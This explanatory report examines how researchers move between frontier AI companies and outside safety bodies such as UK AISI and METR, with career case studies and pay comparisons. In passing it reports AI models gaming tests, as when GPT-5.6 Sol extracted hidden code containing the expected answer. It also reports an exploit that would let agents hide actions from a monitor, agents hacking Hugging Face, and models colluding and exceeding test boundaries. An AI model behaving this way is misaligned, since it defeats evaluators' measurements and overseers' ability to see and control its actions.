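# Staff movement between frontier AI companies and outside AI safety bodies

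## Which outside bodies check frontier AI companies, and what expertise do they need?

Frontier AI companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, develop the most capable general AI models. A much smaller set of outside safety bodies studies these models, tests them, or proposes rules for how companies should develop and release them, but does not build such models itself. These bodies include government institutes, independent evaluators, and research or policy nonprofits.

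Some researchers leave frontier AI companies for government institutes or nonprofits, and others move the opposite way. This matters because the outside bodies exist to check the companies' work, and many of the people who understand that work best learned it at a company. A body that hires them gains their knowledge, but they may also bring their outlook and friendships with them.

### A government institute, an evaluator and a research nonprofit

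The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By its own account, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, tests leading models before their public release, informs British and allied policymakers about the risks, and funds outside research. It also develops Inspect, a free testing framework that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The institute has recently moved closer to rule-making. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham to brief him on the growing risks (AI Security Institute, 2026). In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in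 the sand*, the government promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

UK AISI has no legal power to compel companies to do anything, including provide a model for testing. It passes its findings to developers so that they can strengthen safeguards, but it does not approve or ban models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had looked at them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Access was restored after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded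 in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found the same lack of legal power in all three of the earliest institutes, the British, American and Japanese, which work through research, standards and cooperation instead.

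METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that evaluates whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. It measures what agents can do, investigates incidents and assesses the companies' safety claims. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier company employees, though it does use a great deal of free model access from the companies. According to METR's *Careers* page, its staff helped propose capability threshold policies (this report's term), in which a company commits to adding safeguards or stopping when its models reach a stated level of dangerous capability. Most major developers now have such a policy.

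METR's access depends on agreements with the companies, and the terms vary. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of unpublished information. The companies had no right to approve the final text, but they could redact non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of that information. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement calls, including how hard it fought redactions.

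Redwood Research is a research nonprofit whose recent work overlaps with evaluation. After OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let researchers from Redwood and METR examine internal records of the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The same two nonprofits tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents that summer. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, as CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported. The public received only a broad summary of the 61 pages given to OpenAI. Policy nonprofits such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank, work less directly with the models. Both kinds of nonprofit can only publish their work and use whatever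 access a company chooses to grant.

Because none of these bodies can compel a company to cooperate, they depend on staff who know what to ask for, notice when an answer is incomplete, and produce findings that the company's own engineers cannot easily dismiss.

### Four kinds of expertise

General machine-learning skill is the ability to design an experiment on a model, write the code that runs it and interpret the output. Evaluators don't need a frontier company to learn or use this skill. People learn it at universities, in ordinary technology firms, and by working with models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Three of the fifteen model evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* had no company involvement. They covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their weights.

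Tacit knowledge of training and running frontier models is harder to get. People learn it by doing the work and seldom write it down. It includes how large training runs go wrong and what the early signs look like. Only the companies train models at that scale, so only their staff get the practice. Outsiders can still learn some of it. UK AISI says its collaborations give it privileged access to the companies' development approaches, and an engineer who has trained smaller models will recognise many of the same failures. How much experience with small runs applies to the largest ones is an important open question.

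Knowledge of how a particular company makes decisions is different again: who can delay a release, which warnings reach the chief executive, whether anyone reads the safety report before the launch date is fixed. Experience at one company is a poor guide to another here, and it goes stale when managers change. An outsider can ask, of course. METR sends the companies questionnaires. But the answers come from the party under examination, and staff who speak candidly may not be quotable. Under the terms that Apollo Research, a British evaluator, agreed with OpenAI in November 2026, it cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the point independently. (The terms appear in a commentary by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.)

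Some of the expertise these bodies need comes from fields outside AI, such as biosecurity, cyber security, statistics and law. AI companies have no natural advantage in these fields, and governments know more than they do in some of them. When ministers renamed UK AISI, they announced that it would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the Home Office and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given early versions of its o3 model to the US AI Safety Institute for cyber and biological testing, and to UK AISI for tests that included cyber and chemical capabilities.

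Statistics may be the most underrated item on that list. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Much of the problem was a survey of model use. METR objected to its sample size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. A good social scientist with no experience of training AI models could have raised the same objections.

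People can gain tacit knowledge of work at the largest scale, and knowledge of a company's own decisions, only inside a frontier company. The other two kinds of knowledge are available elsewhere, though an outside body may still find it convenient to hire someone who learned all four in one job.

### One test, from request to report

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm claims about a model's safety or add evidence for them. A well-documented example is METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's June 2026 model.

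OpenAI brought METR in before launch under a standard non-disclosure agreement. It supplied the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions. It also gave METR the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), a setup guide for outside assessors, and updated answers to an earlier METR questionnaire. Arranging this kind of access takes legal knowledge to draft the agreement, machine-learning skill to recognize that the raw chain of thought is worth requesting, and some familiarity with the company to know what else it holds.

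Evaluators also have to keep unreleased models confidential. METR (2026) said in February that its staff give each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and that only the researchers on that evaluation, who work in a private copy of the code, may see the model's output. This is information security work, which someone from a bank or an intelligence agency might do better than someone from an AI company. Cybersecurity expertise also helps evaluators contain the model. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries of the test.

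METR then ran the model on its suite of software tasks. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that many older evaluations simply prompted a model as a user would. METR's tasks require the model to act as an agent, and building the surrounding software that lets it do so takes general machine-learning skill and ordinary engineering.

Scoring was where the trouble started. The suite yields a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore worked out the figure in three ways:

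| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

For comparison, when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it could report a single figure of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. A statistician can put an interval around each of the three new figures, but choosing among them requires a view about what cheating shows about a model's real ability. METR declined to choose because it considered none of them robust.

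METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's capability threshold policy. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's own monitoring had also caught the model misbehaving, and OpenAI had told METR about it, which METR took as a sign that any worse tendencies would come to light too. That inference depends on how OpenAI trains its models (whether it penalises bad reasoning in the chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide it) and on how its staff monitor internal use. This is the one step that plainly calls for tacit knowledge and knowledge of the company, and it is the step METR was least able to check. METR wrote that no traditional pre-release test could establish whether future models were merely getting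 better at evading the monitors, and that finding out would take deep access to internal systems.

Finally, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. The informal understanding was that they would look only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. The report came out on 26 June. According to R&D World, OpenAI released the model to a limited group of partners the same day.

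Most of this work used skills that people can learn without joining a frontier company. That may not hold for other assessments, because METR was mainly measuring capability here. Newer assessments look further inside the companies. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let METR look for misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), which will be considerably harder for an assessor who has never watched such a run.

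### The forms a move can take

An outside body that lacks some piece of expertise can bring it in by several routes.

Hiring is the simplest form of staff movement. The person leaves one employer for another and answers only to the new one. The AI Security Institute's technical staff includes senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A hire brings tacit knowledge that the new employer keeps for as long as the person stays, though it becomes outdated as the companies' methods change.

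A person on secondment works under the host's direction for a set period but remains employed by their home organization, which often keeps paying their salary. A company engineer seconded to a government institute may know current methods, but also knows that the company will still appraise their performance, which could make them reluctant to criticize it.

Advisers work part-time and usually keep a main job elsewhere. UK AISI has an advisory board that includes the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, and METR lists its advisers separately from its staff. Outside bodies can easily get subject knowledge from advisers, but advisers are poorly suited to work that requires studying data for a month.

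An embedded assessor stays on the outside body's payroll but works inside the company, with access to its systems and staff. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI on these terms in the summer of 2026. Unlike a secondee, the assessor takes no direction from the company on what to conclude. Of the four arrangements, only this one allows someone who has never been a company's employee to learn how it makes decisions, and only if the company lets the assessor see those decisions.

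Do outside bodies depend on frontier companies for staff, or could they find and train enough experts elsewhere? If they do depend on the companies, does that change the rules they propose?

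## Who has moved, and in which direction?

The best-documented moves are from frontier companies to outside bodies. Former OpenAI and DeepMind staff founded METR, built up the research side of UK AISI and led safety work at the first American institute. Other people have moved in the opposite direction. Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of moves either way. The evidence consists of staff lists, a few well-known careers, and a network analysis that is mostly about the companies.

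### Who leads the outside bodies?

Company alumni are people now at an outside body who earlier worked for a frontier company. In the table below, "leader" means a body's head, chair, vice-chair, or director of research or strategy. A leader counts as an alumnus if a public biography records a job of any length, in any role, at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind (or at DeepMind or Google Brain, which merged to form it in 2023). If the available biography lists no such employer, the entry is "none stated" rather than "no", because short biographies leave jobs out.

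The table covers the British and American government bodies and METR. It leaves out the EU AI Office, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and four other nonprofits that work on AI safety (FAR.AI, Transluce, AVERI and the Center for AI Safety), so it can't be used to calculate a share for the whole field.

| Body | Leader and post | Latest record | Earlier career | Frontier company job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
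| UK AISI | Henry de Zoete, director | November 2026 | Government adviser, technology founder | None stated |
| UK AISI | Nate Burnikell, chief strategy officer | November 2026 | Civil service | None stated |
| UK AISI | Ian Hogarth, chair | June 2026 | Technology investor and entrepreneur | None stated |
| UK AISI | Jade Leung, vice-chair | September 2026 | OpenAI, then UK AISI | Yes |
| UK AISI | Chris Summerfield, research director | June 2026 | University of Oxford | Unclear |
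| US centre (CAISSI) | Arvind Raman, acting director | November 2026 | Director of the centre's parent agency | None stated |
| METR | Beth Barnes, founder and chief executive | September 2026 | DeepMind, OpenAI, Alignment Research Center | Yes |
| METR | Chris Painter, president | September 2026 | Not stated | None stated |

Two of the eight (25%) are confirmed alumni. Summerfield may be a third, which would raise the share to 38%. AISI's *About* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford as past employers of Summerfield and his colleague Geoffrey Irving, but doesn't specify which of them worked where. With so few people, a single appointment moves the figure by about 12 percentage points.

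At UK AISI, company alumni have held technical posts while people from government ran the institute. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, went on to a senior job in its parent department, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. His successor, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and returned there in August 2026, when Henry de Zoete took over (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). De Zoete had advised the Prime Minister on AI until July 2024, a job in which he led the work to set up the institute (Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*).

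Burnikell's career is more interesting for the question of expertise, because he was a career civil servant who ran the teams that test frontier models. According to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the taskforce that became the institute and later led its technical research and evaluation teams, although UKTN described him as a newcomer. Before joining the taskforce, he had worked on Covid-19, supply chains and housing for Ukrainian refugees. He presumably relied on specialists to run the teams, and some of those specialists had worked at AI companies.

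In March 2025 UK AISI listed six leaders: Ilott, Hogarth, Summerfield, Leung as chief technology officer, and Irving and Yarin Gal as research directors. Two of the six, Leung and Irving, were confirmed frontier-company alumni. The share is now one in five, again leaving Summerfield aside. That comparison is shaky because Leung and Irving both gave up full-time technical posts in 2026, and the table has no entry for a new chief technology officer or chief scientist. If either successor came from a frontier company, the share would be back where it was.

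The American body, CAISI, has had trouble keeping a leader. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The government had already hired and fired another director within days in April. Raman was still doing both jobs in November (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, but nobody had disclosed their names, so these moves can't be coded.

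Neither METR nor UK AISI publishes enough to work out what share of its technical staff are alumni of the three frontier companies. In late November 2026 METR named 25 technical staff but gave no past employers. UK AISI describes its 100-plus technical staff as coming from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", with no breakdown. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a similar mix of staff from intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies. "Industry" and "technology companies" both include many employers besides those three companies, so these descriptions would fit a staff with many alumni or very few.

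The newspaper gave one example from below the top tier. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the staff who attack a model to find weaknesses in its safeguards), was 25 and had joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. One example is weak evidence about a staff of a hundred, but it shows that the institute can put someone without a long company career in charge of work that the companies act on.

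### Three careers

Geoffrey Irving worked at Google Brain before he led teams at OpenAI and then at DeepMind. In December 2023, he left DeepMind to become a research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute, which had been set up a month earlier. He started in April 2024, after spending some of the gap on family travel and a mathematics project, as he recalls in *Reflections on AISI*. Within days he was helping to get the technical details right in the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies, including DeepMind's owner, Google, made in May 2024.

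He estimated that about 80% of his technical advice at the institute was at first narrow, on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), and 20% was broad. By the end the proportions had reversed, and he was dividing his time among most of the institute's research teams. He also met civil servants, lawyers and policy specialists to work out how the government should deal with AI. He had become chief scientist by June 2026, when he announced that he would leave for family reasons, return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. He said he would stay on as an adviser to the institute.

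Irving has moved twice between companies, once from a company to a government institute, and once from that institute to a nonprofit. A survey of the AI industry would record only the moves between companies, while a survey of the outside bodies would record the other two and might treat his departure for the nonprofit as a loss to the institute, even though he is staying in the same field.

Jade Leung led the Governance team at OpenAI before she helped to establish UK AISI, which tests the companies' models, and became its chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, a post with a much wider brief, and she did both jobs for about a year. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister credited her with an AI deal with Ukraine and with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government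 has set aside for data centres. She stepped back from both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

The coding rule puts Leung and Irving in the same category, though they would have brought different knowledge with them. A governance job like Leung's at OpenAI would teach someone a good deal about how the company makes decisions, but much less about how a large training run goes wrong. Irving led research teams, so he had more opportunity to gain that kind of tacit knowledge, although he says little in his public account about how much he took part in the largest runs. To find out whether outside bodies depend on the companies for technical know-how, a researcher would have to record each alumnus's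 role as well as their employer.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano share the third career path. At DeepMind, Barnes worked with the chief scientist to forecast progress using scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. At OpenAI, she helped to develop safety targets and checked code-writing models for misalignment before release, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. She now does similar work at METR, outside the AI companies.

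Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. Barnes ran a model evaluation project there that began in 2022. In September 2023 the project's team announced that it would become a separate organisation, now METR, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Emma Abele, now an adviser and board member, started working with Barnes in March 2023 and helped turn the project into an independent nonprofit, according to METR's *Emma Abele*.

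Christiano then went into government, becoming head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) in 2024. His appointment caused a dispute. BABL AI's *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute* names four others who joined the leadership with him, as well as a director and a chief technology officer who were already in post.

Two former OpenAI employees created the evaluator METR, and one of them became the government's head of AI safety. METR partners with UK AISI, which also helps fund it, and it advises the EU AI Office under contract. Government bodies can therefore draw on what Barnes learned at the companies without hiring her. The influence of company alumni is hard to measure from employment records alone, because a government institute with no alumni on its staff might still use methods that alumni developed.

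In the moves traced here, none of the four people returned to a frontier company. This does not show that such returns are rare, since these careers are well known because they led from the companies into public roles.

### The "Pathways to AGI" network

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) comes closest to a systematic map of who has moved where. Fletcher and Khan, at the University of Salford in England, linked about 60 named people to about 40 organisations. They selected people with key leadership roles in developing large language models, the kind of AI that underlies chatbots. A line in their diagram can stand for a job, a research collaboration or an investment, and people and organisations with more lines appear larger. Size therefore reflects general connectedness rather than the number of job moves.

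Fletcher and Khan found that more moves began or ended at OpenAI than at any other organisation. OpenAI had drawn many of its early researchers from Google Brain. Around the turn of 2021, eight people left OpenAI over a disagreement about safety and founded Anthropic. A second large group left from 2024 onwards for a new company, Thinking Machines Lab, and three of that group (Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz) returned to OpenAI together in January 2026. Fletcher and Khan suggest several possible reasons for the return, including better offers and the computing resources that only a large company has.

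These leaders didn't stay anywhere for long. The founders of Thinking Machines Lab had spent three to four years at OpenAI on average, and Anthropic's founders between two and four. Short stays mean that outside bodies can hire experienced people fairly often, but also that what a new hire knows about their old company soon goes out of date.

Fletcher and Khan also conclude that people with a safety background tend to leave for Anthropic or new ventures, while more commercially minded people stay at OpenAI or return to it. Jan Leike is one of their good examples. He had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, and in May 2024 he left, said publicly that safety had fallen behind product work, and joined Anthropic. But the selection rule makes other patterns hard to find, because a safety researcher who leaves for a government institute or an evaluator has stopped developing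 language models and so is unlikely to be among the 60. Fletcher and Khan discuss only moves between companies. They don't mention Irving, Leung, Barnes or Christiano, all safety or governance specialists who left for destinations missing from the map.

Their broader finding is that the field is insular. They trace the technical traditions of nearly all the leading companies to a few institutions, and argue that the companies share many assumptions about safety as a result. If they are right, an outside body does not get much variety by recruiting equally from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because many of those recruits will have learned from the same people. However, the argument is based on a small group at the top, and the companies' ordinary engineers may have come from a wider range of places.

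### What the counts miss

Moves by senior staff leave a public record. When Leung changed jobs, the British government published an announcement with a tribute from the Prime Minister. When Antony Declercq, UK AISI's head of institutional strategy, went to the research organisation RAND Europe, RAND's *Antony Declercq* covered the move in one sentence. His listed career includes no frontier company, so a study that looked only for company alumni would miss him. But an engineer who leaves an AI company for an evaluator may appear as a new name on a staff page, with no date or previous employer, or may not appear at all.

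Staff pages also distort the picture of which way people move, because they list only current staff. Someone who joins METR from OpenAI will probably be on METR's page for years, but anyone who leaves METR for OpenAI disappears from it. The frontier companies do not publish comparable lists of their whole staff, so a researcher who counted moves from these pages would find many people leaving the companies and hardly anyone joining them, whatever the true numbers were. UK AISI is a partial exception, because it still quotes Irving and Gal to prospective recruits, with "former" in front of their titles. But an institute has little reason to quote people who left on bad terms or after a few months. Old copies of staff pages are more useful, since anyone can compare copies from two dates and look up where the missing people went.

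The share of company alumni among a body's leaders could overstate or understate their share of the whole staff. It would be an overstatement if a nonprofit evaluator, which depends on the companies for access, needed a founder they already knew and trusted, and that founder then hired graduates and academics. A government institute may instead prefer a director who knows ministers and can manage public money, with company alumni further down running the research, in which case the leaders' share would be too low. UK AISI has followed something like the second pattern, and METR fits the first at least in having that kind of founder, so averaging the two bodies would hide the difference.

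A proper count would have to follow a complete group of people, including those who stayed put. For example, a researcher could take everyone credited on the frontier companies' 2023 safety papers and find where each worked three years later, then do the same for everyone on the outside bodies' technical staff in 2023. Comparing the two counts would show how departures from the companies compare with moves into them from outside bodies or government. Both counts would be imperfect, since paper authorship leaves out many engineers and some people keep no public record of their employment. The outside bodies could make the job much easier by publishing the last employer of each technical hire, even as totals without names.

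Such a study would also need to report both the percentage of company staff who leave for outside bodies and the percentage of outside bodies' staff who come from companies. Because the companies are far larger than the bodies that check them, the first could be tiny while the second is large. Ten researchers would be less than 1% of the staff of a company with several thousand employees, but 40% of the technical staff METR listed in November 2026.

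## Why do people leave the companies, and what holds them there?

The outside bodies are small, so a few people's career decisions can change them a lot. Three researchers have publicly explained why they left companies for these bodies. Geoffrey Irving joined UK AISI from Google DeepMind in 2024. Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR in the late summer of 2026, and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR at about the same time. None complained about how his employer had treated him.

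### The reasons movers give

Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI. He thought most people at the companies meant well, but that competition pushed them to put speed before caution. He believed governments could help them coordinate on safer choices. He also expected to achieve more at AISI than on a company's safety team, because very few senior researchers were doing technical work connected to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one favoured AISI.

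Irving also gave a more personal reason. Safety work inside a company can also speed up AI progress overall. He believed the work was often worth doing anyway, but this side effect made him uneasy from day to day, and the government job came as a relief. He wrote this in his first year there, and his views have since shifted. The essay is also a recruitment pitch. It appeared on the institute's own website, makes no serious complaint about working there, and ends by inviting readers to apply.

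Benton had led a safety research team at Anthropic, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). His main concern was that nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition leads every frontier company, including Anthropic, to underinvest in safety. He thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic's models had not caused an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. He would count it as a win if AI progress merely stayed at its present pace. He believes the technical means of limiting the pace could be built, but that political will is missing, as is legal protection for companies that might break antitrust law by agreeing to restrain themselves. He doubts the political will can develop while a company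 could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. At METR, he hopes to show that independent checks are possible.

He wants the public to demand four things of the companies:

- They should disclose more about how fast their models are improving, and about their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.
- They should face stricter requirements to report safety incidents and near-misses.
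- Their safety frameworks should meet minimum standards of adequacy.
- They should submit to independent assessments of whether they meet those standards.

OpenAI had already called for some of this. Rai (2026) reports in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* that, two days before Benton's post, the company called for mandatory national rules that included incident reporting and independent safety assessments. Companies would probably find it harder to accept disclosing progress towards self-improvement, because their rivals would read the disclosures too. Benton is also asking for more of the work that his new employer, METR, does. METR therefore has an interest in such a rule, though it would gain access and influence rather than fees.

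In a post on X quoted in The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026), Engels said that he had enjoyed his work at DeepMind and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that he chose METR because of how high he thought the stakes were. He wanted companies to pace development so that "capabilities don't outrun our ability to align models". According to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’*, he saw recent incidents in which models had colluded and hacked into companies as evidence that the systems were not aligned well enough to begin improving themselves safely, though he did not think the incidents were necessarily catastrophic.

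At METR, Engels plans to study where misalignment comes from in training and whether current safeguards are sufficient. He could presumably have done some of this at DeepMind, but METR's staff can tell the public that a company's safeguards are inadequate without the company's permission. They may still need its permission to publish the evidence.

### Protest is easier to see than ambition

People who publicly explain why they left are probably not typical leavers, because someone who resigns over a danger to humanity has more reason to announce it than someone who resigns for a bigger grant of shares. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, his announcement had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In February, CNN (2026) covered the resignation of Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, who wrote that "the world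 is in peril". Protest resignations also extend beyond safety research. Several Google employees said publicly that they had resigned over the company's April deal with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

Many other people move from one AI company to another. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind today's language models, was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, cited figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic's reputation for safety may explain some of these moves, but so may its growth and the popularity of its coding models.

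People dissatisfied with a company may move to another company rather than to an outside body. A former DeepMind engineer told Fortune (2026) that colleagues who joined before 2023 expected a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". UK AISI offers technical recruits freedom from product pressure, which should appeal to such people, but a new company with a patient investor can appeal to them too. Jan Leike left OpenAI in protest in 2024 and joined Anthropic.

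Public statements show that fear about AI has led some people to join outside bodies, but not what share of leavers it accounts for. Fear also doesn't make everyone leave. Benton says that many of his former colleagues at Anthropic are terrified of the systems they are building. He says the safety researchers he knows at AI companies feel trapped, because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people will take their place if they stop. Researchers who believe they would be replaced in this way have a moral reason to stay, which an outside body can't overcome by raising its salaries.

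### What each side pays

The pay gap depends heavily on which outside body is hiring. UK AISI says that most of its technical offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a notice for researchers whose ideas do not fit its current teams, divides the top figure into a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395. Employees receive both as ordinary pay, so at this level the allowance almost doubles a specialist's pay. The institute also contributes 28.97% of this base salary, about £21,600 a year, to a pension, but contributes nothing on the allowance.

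The ordinary US federal pay scale stops at a little under $200,000, although agencies can pay more in special cases. An American institute can therefore ordinarily offer an experienced machine-learning researcher roughly what the British one can, but the companies pay more in the United States than in Britain.

METR is much closer to the companies on salary. In *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR advertises a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 and says it might pay exceptional researchers much more. Business Standard, citing Business Insider, put the highest salary in METR's current postings at $503,000. In 2024 METR advertised $158,000 to $365,000 for a research scientist, so the bottom of the range has risen by more than half. It now describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies. METR lists generous benefits, including matched retirement contributions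 of up to 8% of salary, but no equity, because a nonprofit has no shares to give.

The companies' offers are harder to establish because equity is negotiated in private. The most useful public figures are from 2025, and 2026 offers to the most sought-after people may well be higher. The pounds in this table are converted at an assumed rate of $1.30 to the pound.

| Employer | Annual pay | What the figure covers |
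|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 (about $85,000–$189,000) | Salary including allowance |
| US federal agency | Up to just under $200,000 | Salary on the ordinary scale |
| METR, research staff | $250,000–$450,000, sometimes more | Base salary |
| Large technology companies, mid-level to senior research scientists (2025) | $500,000–$2 million | Total package, by a recruiter's estimate |
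| OpenAI, some top researchers (2025) | More than $10 million | Total pay |

Nolan also relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI had offered staff retention bonuses of more than $2 million and additional equity of $20 million or more to try to stop them from joining a rival. Earning $20 million at METR's highest advertised salary would take about 40 years. Few researchers receive such offers, but those who do include some whose knowledge of the largest training runs would be hardest to replace.

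### One researcher's four years

Salary and equity affect a decision to leave in different ways. Equity usually "vests", or becomes the employee's own, in instalments over several years. An employee who leaves normally keeps what has vested and loses the rest.

A senior researcher at a frontier company might have a salary of $400,000 and a new $4 million equity grant that vests evenly over four years. Together these are worth $1.4 million a year, within the 2025 range for senior staff. This example assumes that she leaves before any of the grant has vested, the share price stays flat, and no employer gives her a pay rise, bonus or further grant. METR would pay her $350,000, the middle of its advertised range; UK AISI would pay her its top salary; and a US agency would pay her $195,000. All figures are before tax and exclude pensions.

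| Destination | Salary given up over four years | Unvested equity given up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $200,000 | $4 million | $4.2 million |
| US federal agency | $820,000 | $4 million | $4.8 million |
| UK AISI | $846,000 | $4 million | $4.8 million |

Equity makes up 95% of what she gives up by going to METR, and about 83% if she goes to either government. Even if METR covered her salary loss by offering $50,000 a year more, which is well within its advertised range, she would still be $4 million worse off than if she stayed. UK AISI's pension contribution would offset about $112,000 of her loss over the four years. A rival company could replace the lost equity with a grant of its own, which gives it a large advantage over a nonprofit trying to hire the same person.

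The result is sensitive to the share price. If the shares doubled over the period, she would give up $8 million in equity, and if the company failed she would give up nothing. Anthropic's stock market flotation, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) called a blockbuster, should make it easier for its staff to estimate what their shares will be worth. A market price also makes unvested shares more tempting to wait for, but people whose shares have already vested can sell them, after any waiting period, and then live comfortably on a public salary.

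How much people give up by leaving therefore depends heavily on when they leave. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. A longer-serving researcher might own several years of vested shares and have much less to lose by leaving, but those shares create a conflict of interest if she later assesses the company that issued them.

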